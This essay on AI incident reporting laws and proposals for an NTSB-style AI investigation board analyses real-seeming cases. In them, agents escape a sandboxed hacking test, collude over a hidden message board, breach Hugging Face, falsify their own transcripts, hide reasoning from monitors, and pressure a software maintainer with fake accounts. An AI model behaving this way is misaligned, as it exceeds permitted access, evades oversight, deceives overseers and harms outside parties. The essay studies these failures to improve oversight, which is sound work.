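A much broader definition could bring the agency more reports than it can handle. Another part of Moran's bill covers any behavior "expressing that the model is attempting to evade human oversight", get around safeguards or obtain unauthorized access. Agents constantly run into blocked actions and often look for another way to finish a task. For example, if a developer's agents carried out ten million tasks a day and one in 100,000 involved such an attempt, the company would have to file 100 reports a day. Most would concern the same few behaviors. The bill also requires reports of dangerous capabilities, so a developer could have to report a strong new model before it had done anything. Officials need that information, but it should be filed separately from reports of events.

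It may be better to require prompt individual reports for serious incidents and regular totals for minor ones, with a few examples of each pattern. A developer could report each month how often its agents tried to leave a restricted environment and which controls stopped them. It would also have to report the number of tasks, or a growing company would appear to be getting more dangerous just because more people were using its product. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, considers how to combine thresholds for mandatory reporting with voluntary channels. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposed adding a channel for reports from the public and an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

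Defining a reportable incident can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later officials still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The institute expects similar trouble with the phrase "critical safety incident". A definition that lists concrete events, as aviation's does, would avoid some of this trouble. For example, "an agent made a network connection outside its permitted list" is easier to apply during an incident than "materially increased catastrophic risk".

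Under-reporting is probably the greater danger for serious events. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents, have to file more reports and look worse than one that barely checks. Matias and Zhang note that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Companies could have found these incidents earlier, but they did not search until there was a public scandal.

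A candid report may state which safeguard failed and when engineers first knew. As Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor could use that information as readily as a safety researcher could. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section makes reports confidential but does not keep them out of court. Members of the public could also submit reports under that section, which would include a company's own employees, but the bill does not protect employees from retaliation by their employer.

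Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would protect reports much more broadly than aviation's rules do. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it in a civil, criminal or administrative case, although they could still prove the same facts from other sources. In aviation, the ban on using NTSB reports in court applies to suits for damages, and NASA's confidential reporting system excludes accidents and crimes. The bill would also bar federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the developer, except to respond to risks to national security or public safety. Depending on how courts read that exception, an agency might learn from a report that a company's controls were poor but be unable to use the report to require better ones. Protecting reports from use in lawsuits while letting regulators act on the dangers they describe would preserve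 most of the incentive to report and interfere less with regulation.

### Beyond the largest models

Every American law and bill in the table except Moran's starts from the computation used to train a model. Matias and Zhang argue that this cannot account for the danger of agents, which depends on how independently they act, where people use them and which tools they have. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration in June 2026 in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread from device to device. A thief or a careless student could run such a worm without any frontier developer knowing. The FRONTIER Act would make this gap harder to close because it would let the Under Secretary raise the computation threshold but not lower it.

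Open-weight models cause a related problem because their developers cannot see what the models do on other people's computers. A reporting duty placed only on developers will therefore produce few reports about them. In their memo, Matias and Zhang propose extending the duty to every organization that supplies or deploys a system. A hospital or bank would then report an agent's failure directly, whichever model it ran on. Because this would bring in many small organizations with little expertise, Matias and Zhang want reports to be easier to file. They also call for common standards for describing and analyzing incidents, and for rules on conflicts of interest, because they find that the RAISE Act gives some organizations reasons to avoid reporting.

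Moran's bill lets the Commerce Secretary set thresholds based on capability instead, which could cover smaller models, but it still focuses on national security and public safety. A hiring program that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants, or a medical chatbot that gives bad advice to a few people at a time, could do a lot of harm without threatening either.

Public databases fill part of this gap. The AI Incident Database and a similar collection run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) include events such as a wrongful arrest after a facial-recognition error. Both take most of their cases from the news, which probably covers only a small fraction of the total, according to *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024). Journalists are more likely to hear about a harm when a victim is willing to talk. They had little chance of finding 20 unfinished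 visa applications, and near misses inside a company are even harder to find. The databases therefore cannot show how common a failure is or whether it is becoming more frequent.

In 2024, Croxton and colleagues proposed a voluntary federal reporting hub, probably run by NIST, which does not punish companies and could receive reports as NASA does from pilots. They estimated it would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Its staff would follow up on credible reports and share them with other agencies. The FRONTIER Act does not provide for that follow-up, and the registration fees it would charge large developers are meant to cover only the cost of running the registry.

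## Investigating an AI incident

Officials can learn from a developer's report that something went wrong, but often not why. Unlike a plane crash, an AI incident usually leaves no site for investigators to secure. Most of the evidence is on the developer's computers, and the people best able to interpret it work for the developer.

Without that evidence, outsiders mostly have to guess why a system failed. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) tried to infer technical causes from the public reports in the AI Incident Database. Outsiders nearly always know what a system was for and can often learn what technology it used, but they have to rely on expert judgment to identify what failed inside it.

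### The evidence and how long it lasts

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says that investigators need logs of an agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity logs | What the agent did, and in what order | They may be incomplete, or the agent may have altered them |
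| Prompts | The task and the limits the agent was given | They may contain users' private information |
| Model version and settings | Which model to test, and which safeguards were on | Developers replace models every few months |
| Written reasoning | How the agent arrived at its next step | It may not reflect what drove the action |
| Training records | Whether training rewarded the behavior | They are enormous and commercially secret |
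| Tool records | What websites and other software sent back | Other companies often hold them |

A small piece of evidence can explain an incident. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The cause was a change to its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer adds to users' conversations. An investigator who had the model and the conversations but not the system prompt might have blamed the model's training.

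Investigators can only examine logs that a company has kept. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. The search missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering files for outside investigators. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. If it had deleted its logs after three months, nobody would have found the January incident.

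The federal guidance of October 2026 asks developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did, analyze the root cause and strengthen controls before they restart a system. It also asks for tamper-resistant logs, as Hoefer notes. These matter more for AI than for aviation because an AI agent, unlike an aircraft, can try to alter the record of its own actions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied the Hugging Face breach. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts to show a different action from the one they had taken. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out that agents had deleted other records. Developers should therefore store logs where the agents cannot access them.

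### Running the model again

A language model can behave differently each time, even from the same starting point, whereas an engineer can expect two identical bolts to break at about the same load. The model's behavior varies because the software normally picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, and a different word early in a task can lead to a different plan hours later. Changes in the model's surroundings can also affect what it does. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-support agent that would work properly on a quiet day but offers generic advice whenever a limit on database requests keeps it from looking up an order.

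A rerun in which nothing goes wrong proves little. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of attempts, there is about a 37% chance that 100 reruns will all look safe (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). The original run can also mislead. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a research model stopped its attack once it recognized that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in that transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

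Reruns also let investigators repeat an event with one detail changed, which is impossible with a crash. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, a model that had uploaded malicious code to a public software library while writing that it was in a simulation. Staff went back to the point just before the model committed to this plan and added signs that the internet connection was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the code by the original route.

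Another experiment tested a reminder to stay within the assigned task. When the reminder came at the end of the transcript, the model stopped at once 90% of the time. When it came three steps earlier, the model stopped only 40% of the time. This suggests that the model tended to continue what it was already doing, which gives engineers something specific to fix. But these experiments used simulated responses, and the edited transcripts still contained some of the model's earlier misconduct, which may have made further misconduct more likely.

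### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning as they work, in a record called a chain of thought. This is the closest thing investigators have to a cockpit voice recording, and they would be much worse off without it. But the reasons a model writes down may not be what caused its behavior.

In July Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its staff had since shown the results of Mythos 5's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made this judgment for only about 1% of its actions.

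Asking the model afterward did not settle the matter, because its answers changed with the wording of the question. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time under ordinary questioning and 27% when told its answer was private. Even so, Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. A board could use them to decide what to look for in the logs and what to test in reruns.

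Developers can also damage this evidence during training. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers penalized models for reasoning about cheating, and the models learned to hide that reasoning. A board would need the training records to find out whether a developer had done something similar.

Interpretability tools examine the activity inside a model instead of the text it produces. Anthropic used one tool that describes this activity in paragraphs of plain language and another that scores how closely the activity matches particular words. The descriptions can include made-up details and the scores cover only single words, so Anthropic counted a result as meaningful when both tools indicated the same idea. The results "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state.

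Another tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about a different model's internal activity. In a test, it recovered 21% of hidden words, compared with 4% for the best alternative, according to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026). Other researchers reported in August that these oracles do significantly worse without a safe base model, which investigators of a misbehaving model may not have. For now, interpretability can suggest explanations to test but is too unreliable to establish a probable cause by itself.

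### Sorting the causes

Ezell and colleagues adapt a method from accident investigation that traces a chain of causes back from the final mistake. They divide the causes into

- system factors, which stay the same wherever people use the agent, such as its training data, training methods, system prompt and surrounding software,
- contextual factors, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a malicious web page, and
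- cognitive errors, meaning failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. This incident has three causes, and each suggests a different repair. The page contained an attack, so the business using the agent could block untrusted sites. The developer's software failed to filter the page, so the developer could improve the filter. The agent treated the page's text as an order, so the developer could retrain the model.

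The framework helps investigators list possible causes, but they may still be unable to tell which ones mattered. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes that each seemed beneficial had combined badly. Anthropic had complete access to its own training data and still found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The NTSB can name several causes for one crash, and an AI board would often have to do the same, with less certainty about each.

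AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* notes that the framework does not cover agents that appear to act on purpose or explain how to choose between competing explanations. The framework also lacks a separate category for management. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite includes poor supervision and company practices, both of which were important in the Hugging Face breach.

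### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or one another. Some found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale.

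| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to an ExploitGym test; the on-call team advises that there is no need to stop it |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI discovers that someone has taken over an internal service and shuts it down |
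| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
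| July 21 | OpenAI informs the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

Hugging Face's investigation of the breach was essential. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company hired outside forensic specialists and reported the breach to law enforcement. Hugging Face's analysts counted about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files on July 20, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach. Until then, the companies had not known that they were investigating the same event.

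OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

The researchers also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers. But the agents did not think they could use these answers, because they had read a paper about the test and expected a grader to check how they had obtained each one. OpenAI was not running that check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader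 worked. If so, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

All three kinds of cause contributed. The research model was unusually persistent, and part of its training took place while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into by the permitted method, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. The agents then acted on a false assumption about the grader, and many joined the attack after writing that it was outside their task.

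Managers also missed several chances to stop it. One team had seen the message board in May, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand its significance in early July. They fixed the weakness they had found and restarted the tests two days after shutting down the compromised service.

### What the investigations left open

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to events between June 26 and July 13. METR did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on July 19, or OpenAI's handling of the alerts. An OpenAI researcher said that agents had learned in training to cooperate in certain cases, which might explain why so many joined in. The scope excluded that question, as well as whether the research model might have influenced OpenAI's products, for example by generating training data for other models.

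Much of what the public knows about these questions therefore comes from OpenAI. The company reports that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test can fall more than 100-fold when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Confirmation of this figure by an independent team would be reassuring, but METR's assignment did not include checking OpenAI's report.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also says it worried that its report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. A board with a legal right to investigate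 would have much less reason to worry about this because it wouldn't need an invitation.

There was too much evidence for METR's researchers to read, so they used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Those agents missed data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and failed to make clear that one attacker's use of stolen credentials was malicious. METR noticed no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have caught any. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built software, *Transect* (2026), that lets reviewers check an automated reading of a long transcript against the passages it is based on.

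### What a board could have demanded

A board with subpoena power could have chosen its own dates and questions. It could have demanded the research model's training records, transcripts from May and from July 13 to 19, and staff messages about the June 27 alert. It could also have questioned under oath the people who let the test continue in June and those who approved the restart in July. These records and interviews would probably have explained much more about why OpenAI missed the warnings, a question METR was not there to investigate.

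A board would have had good reason to ask immediately whether the agents' messages from before July 6 still existed. OpenAI switched to a new copy of the internal service that day and told METR that the switch had erased them. But OpenAI also says that it preserved the old copy's storage when it took the service offline the day before. METR saw only one transcript from before July 6. If the messages are gone, a subpoena can't recover them, which is why GovAI wants the law to specify in advance which data developers must keep.

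A commenter on METR's report on the forum LessWrong asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", and for legislation if companies would not grant it voluntarily. Anthropic has since partly met this request. Its agreement with METR on its own four incidents runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. These terms are much better, but they required Anthropic's consent, and another developer could refuse.

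### Access, staff and secrecy

A board would need access to the weights of the exact model involved to repeat the experiments that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5. Investigators could work in a secure room at the developer, on computers that the board controls. The board should avoid keeping copies in its own offices, because a collection of several developers' best models would attract capable spy services. It would also need the power to order a developer to keep a model unchanged, as an airline must preserve wreckage. OpenAI encrypted the research model and restricted access to it after the breach, but it did so voluntarily.

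Investigators would have to see trade secrets that they could not publish. OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained and used the research model, saying they were intellectual property. The company should be able to object to publication, but the board should make the final decision. The board would also have to leave out instructions that could help someone repeat an attack, even if the developer did not object.

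A board would need specialists in machine learning, computer security and interpretability, and Congress would probably have to let it pay them more than ordinary federal salaries. It might manage with a small permanent team, but it would need a large computing budget. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing on this investigation, all donated by OpenAI. That is about 0.3% of the NTSB's annual budget request, so a public body could afford to pay for its own. The board should also avoid analyzing evidence with a model from the company under investigation. Using a competitor's model would risk exposing trade secrets unless the board could run it on its own secure computers.

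The developer's engineers would still have to take part, because outsiders can easily misunderstand the data. METR's researchers returned to OpenAI twice, first to clarify how the company had assembled the datasets and then to work with a more complete set. Under a version of the NTSB's party system, engineers could explain the records and check technical facts. The board's staff would run each group, and the company would have no vote on the cause. Hugging Face should also be a party, since it holds independent evidence and has good reason to challenge OpenAI's account.

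Existing government testers have much of the necessary skill, but they may have conflicts of interest too. In July 2026 AISI found that models in its security tests had acted against real people who were not part of the tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) investigated why the model did this, and Anthropic analyzed the incident separately. AISI deserves credit for publishing the results, but it had run the tests, so it was partly investigating itself.

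### Reports that nobody required

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the website of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, for answers that did not exist. They tried to break into the site and impersonated Epoch's staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, they recognized it as a copy and twice returned to the real one. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents did not get access to any private data.

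Neely (2026) points out in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that both organizations published reports on November 13, although no regulator required them to. Trajectory described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave, the sort of management failure that METR could not examine at OpenAI. Epoch proposed that companies testing agents should get informed consent beforehand, monitor the agents during the test, and report fully afterward.

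Neely thinks each organization was candid partly because it knew the other would publish. If that is right, voluntary reporting works best when an outside victim notices the incident and can tell who caused it. When OpenAI's agents took over an internal service in June, nobody outside the company could expose it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the public did not learn that the trouble had begun in May until OpenAI staff described it at a security conference in August, after the breach.

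Even when outsiders notice something, they may not know whom to ask. The research organization Transluce publishes reports on agents' activity on the public internet. In October its volunteers described what might be agents searching historical newspapers, but Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists both the model and its operator as unknown. Business relationships can also delay publication. Irregular's testing environment was involved in several companies' disclosures. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly before releasing its findings.

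## Turning findings into changes, and keeping the board independent

An investigation board's findings lead to changes only if someone else acts on them. In August 1969, two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The NTSB then asked the federal railroad regulator to look into equipment that stops a train automatically when its crew misses a signal. Congress required such equipment in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railroads finished installing it in late 2020. By the NTSB's count, the equipment could have prevented more than 150 accidents over those five decades that killed about 300 people in total.

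### What gives a recommendation force

Publicity takes fewer resources than any of the board's other tools. The board grades the replies to its recommendations and publishes the grades, so a refusal can become news again long after the crash, as the FAA's refusals did in September 2026. No public body keeps a comparable list for AI. Nonprofits track some of the developers' safety promises, but they mostly depend on what the developers choose to reveal.

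Federal law also requires the Transportation Department to respond to the board's recommendations within 90 days, and no AI developer has a similar duty. Congress could create one with little burden by requiring developers to say publicly whether they will carry out a recommendation, by when, and if not, why. The company would still make the decision, but a written refusal would give legislators, customers and reporters something specific to challenge.

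Most of the NTSB's aviation recommendations go to a regulator that can bind the whole industry. Frontier AI has no such regulator, though it may get one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would each create one in the Commerce Department, with power to block dangerous models: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a draft House bill called the SAFE AI Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act that no longer overrides stronger state laws. Meanwhile, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors could do some of the follow-up if they also had to check whether a company had fixed the causes of past incidents. But under the September accord, auditors report their findings to the company's own board.

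Insurers improve aviation safety by setting conditions for coverage. The owner of a fast private plane, for example, may be unable to insure it without regular training on that model. Insurers have learned which conditions to set from decades of crash claims. They have few claims for frontier AI, and some have responded by excluding AI from ordinary business policies. An exclusion may make a customer more careful, but it doesn't help the developer work out which safeguard to repair. A board's reports would give insurers a better basis for setting conditions.

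Large customers can sometimes get changes faster than a regulator can. In June 2023 State Department staff discovered that hackers linked to China were reading the department's email. They noticed it in detailed logs that Microsoft sold at extra cost, so customers on cheaper plans could not see the same signs. After federal officials pressed Microsoft, it agreed to include more of the logs in its standard service. Federal agencies could similarly use AI contracts to require developers to keep their agents' logs and answer a board's recommendations. A small business has much less bargaining power, because only a handful of companies make the leading models.

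Lawsuits matter too, because a company that has received a specific warning will struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Their effect depends on whether plaintiffs may use the board's report. Plaintiffs may not use an NTSB report in a suit over the accident it describes. An AI law could copy that rule for the first incident but let plaintiffs in later cases use the report to show that the developer had been warned. Companies could then speak more freely about a failure without being protected if they repeated it.

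### Candor and liability

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach gave critics plenty to criticize. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on September 10 that Senator Hawley had opened an investigation in response to the report. Hawley called OpenAI's failure to take stronger action "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted important details. In a letter published by Representative Casar's office, House members said OpenAI may have been negligent and called for a full investigation of its culpability. These are fair concerns, but a lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that OpenAI should have written less.

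Prosecutors are a bigger worry for the people involved. The Justice Department has long experience with human hackers, but AP's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that the law is much less clear when an AI agent breaks in. The main federal hacking law mostly punishes people who gain access intentionally, so a prosecutor would want to know what OpenAI's staff understood about the agents' behavior and when. That includes what the on-call team knew on June 27, when it advised against stopping the test. A safety investigator would ask the same people the same questions, and they would have good reason to consult a lawyer before answering.

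Cybersecurity already has this problem. After a breach at Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant investigate, and a federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing it. Since then, lawyers have had a strong reason to ask investigators to write as little as possible, which leaves companies' engineers with less to learn from.

Incident reporting might reduce a careful company's legal risk. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Thierer warned that reports could lead to litigation, and that a policy with this effect would be hard to enact. But a representative of the Future Society, an AI policy group, argued that a company that took part in safety monitoring, learned from reported incidents and made improvements would have evidence that it had acted reasonably. This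 defense is available only to a company that acted on its warnings, and the written record would weaken the case of one that ignored them.

Legislators have four main ways to encourage candor, and they can combine them.

| Design | Who becomes more willing to talk | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports that courts may not use as evidence | The company and its engineers | Victims must prove their case from other evidence, most of which the company holds |
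| Safe harbor | People and companies that made an honest mistake | A company may treat reporting as a cheap way out of a serious penalty |
| Anonymized lessons | Companies worried about their reputation | Customers cannot tell whose product failed |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who know what the company left out | Employees may reveal secrets unnecessarily or make mistaken accusations |

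Anonymity works well for NASA's reports because there are so many pilots. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an account detailed enough to help other engineers would often identify the company. Anonymity would work better for minor near misses, especially those reported by the many businesses that use agents.

NASA's safe harbor mainly protects individuals who fear for their licenses. A safe harbor for AI would also protect companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so it should have stricter conditions. A developer might qualify only if it reported the incident before an outsider exposed it, preserved the evidence and promptly told anyone it had harmed. OpenAI would have failed the first condition in July, because Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. A rule like this would reward companies that monitor their agents closely.

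Whistleblower protection does the least to shield wrongdoing, since it helps people who contradict the official account. California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers, mainly those who work on the most serious risks, but an engineer elsewhere in the company may notice a problem instead. The FRONTIER Act introduced in July has no such protection. Another House bill, H.R. 8516, has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers, according to the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor.

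Keeping a report out of court hurts victims much less if the underlying evidence survives. State AI laws require incident reports, but LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that they do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. Congress should set those requirements before it grants broad protection. Otherwise a company could file a protected report and let its logs expire, leaving an injured person with nothing to use.

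### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried something close to an NTSB for software. President Biden's 2021 executive order on cybersecurity called for review boards modeled on the NTSB, an idea Senator Warner had advocated, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022. Its members, who included senior officials from agencies such as the NSA and the FBI and security experts from companies such as Google, all kept their regular jobs. The board had no subpoena power.

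The board also had little control over its agenda. The executive order required it to begin with SolarWinds, a Russian operation that had hidden malicious code in software used by federal agencies. Officials instead had it review a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. Log4j was a useful subject, but a review of SolarWinds might have embarrassed the Department of Homeland Security, which was one of the hackers' victims.

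The board's best-known report, in April 2024, dealt with the theft of State Department email the previous summer. The hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge customers' login credentials. They got into mailboxes at 22 organizations, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also criticized the company for leaving an inaccurate public explanation of the theft uncorrected for months.

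Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, and Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. The board could not have ordered any of this, but Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the federal government, so it had a strong reason to cooperate and repair its reputation. Another company might have declined to answer the board's questions.

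Senators had discussed this weakness at a hearing a few months earlier. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a research organization, told them that a subpoena could be "a basic and useful mechanism" when companies had profits to protect, but another witness disagreed. According to The Washington Times (2024), conflicts of interest among the board's members would also be hard to eliminate, because cybersecurity experts move between government and industry, and the government relies on the leading firms. The deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google, did not take part in the review of Microsoft, a competitor. Stepping aside deals with the conflict in one case, but if several members have to do so because of ties to the company under review, the board loses much of the expertise it was set up to provide.

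In January 2025 the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that had broken into American telephone companies. On the day President Trump returned to office, the department issued a memo ending all memberships of its advisory committees, including the board's. The department had not rebuilt the board by July 2026.

Most of these failures came from the board's legal basis. Congress could have given the board subpoena power, full-time members, the right to choose its own cases and a better chance of surviving a change of president. The method itself worked reasonably well in the Microsoft case, where part-time members got a very large company to accept a harsh public judgment within eight months of starting.

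But the board never established how the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show it, so even a subpoena would not have produced them. An AI developer might release several new models during an eight-month investigation, so an AI board would have to publish urgent recommendations before its final report, as the NTSB does.

### When a president removes board members

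A statute makes a board harder to abolish, but a president can still change its membership. The White House removed Alvin Brown from the NTSB in May 2025 and Todd Inman in March 2026, according to *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026). Michael Graham, the vice chairman, announced in August that he would retire on October 2, although the Senate had confirmed him to another five-year term in May. His departure would leave three of the five seats filled unless a new member arrived first. The quorum is three, so one more departure could stop the board from adopting its major reports.

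The NTSB's statute lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removing a member. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended this kind of protection in a case about the Federal Trade Commission, which makes rules and takes companies to court. NTSB members can argue that they are different because they only investigate and recommend, and courts may have to decide whether that matters. Anyone designing an AI board now should assume a president will be able to dismiss its members.

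Presidents may be more tempted to interfere with an AI board than with the NTSB. The government buys frontier models, tests them before release and has an agreement with the companies that build them. A finding that federal testers missed an obvious danger, or that a favored company hid one, would be politically awkward.

Congress could make interference less damaging by letting the board's staff open investigations, preserve evidence and publish the factual record even without a quorum. It could also require the president to give Congress written reasons for removing a board member, and it could fund the board for several years at a time. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents much as the NTSB investigates crashes, shows how much funding matters. Congress created it in 1990, but it did not open until 1998, when it had a budget. The administration's budget proposal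 for fiscal 2026 would have closed it.

### Calls for an AI investigation board

The first organized demands after the Hugging Face breach were for an investigation of that incident. On July 30, 2026, a coalition led by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wrote to the Trump administration. According to MeriTalk, the other signatories included representatives of the Future of Life Institute, FAR.AI, Palisade Research and Public Citizen. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reports that the coalition wanted the administration to use independent auditors to find out how the breach had happened. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), dated July 31, asked Congress to open its own investigation and strengthen federal oversight.

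The best-known call for a permanent agency was a September article by Arnold and Llerena, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI. In July, their *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) had argued that the breach showed a need for better rules on sharing information. The September article went further and proposed a body like the NTSB that could compel companies to produce documents and testimony, according to Common Dreams.

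Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to create such a body on September 24. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts. It would examine completed attacks as well as near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal regulation.

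| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | Markey's proposed board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order | Act of Congress |
| Members | Five, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate | Officials and industry experts, serving part-time | Five, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with at most three from one party |
| Subpoena power | Yes | No | Yes |
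| Near misses | Can investigate them | No specific duty | Would investigate narrowly averted hacks |
| Fault and liability | Does not determine liability | Did not determine liability | Would not assign legal fault or liability |

The proposal fixes the Cyber Safety Review Board's worst problems, but its scope is narrow. The board's main reviews would cover hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company, so the board might have to justify investigating its breach as a study of the AI supply chain. The false homicide tip to Philadelphia police would be even harder to include, because the model did not hack anything.

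Foreign victims might also fall outside the main reviews. The day before Markey introduced the bill, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency. The breach happened in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August. Australia's prime minister said the company did not notify him until September 10, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox. An American board could learn a lot from that case and could reasonably invite Australian investigators to take part.

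Under Markey's bill, the board would coordinate with the secretary of commerce. That makes sense while Commerce receives the incident reports, but it could cause trouble if Commerce becomes the regulator, as it would under the MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER proposals, because the board would then have to investigate the department's own mistakes. The board's members would at least be confirmed by the Senate, whereas Commerce and other officials would choose the members of the AI Risk Board in a bill published by Senator Warner's office (2026).

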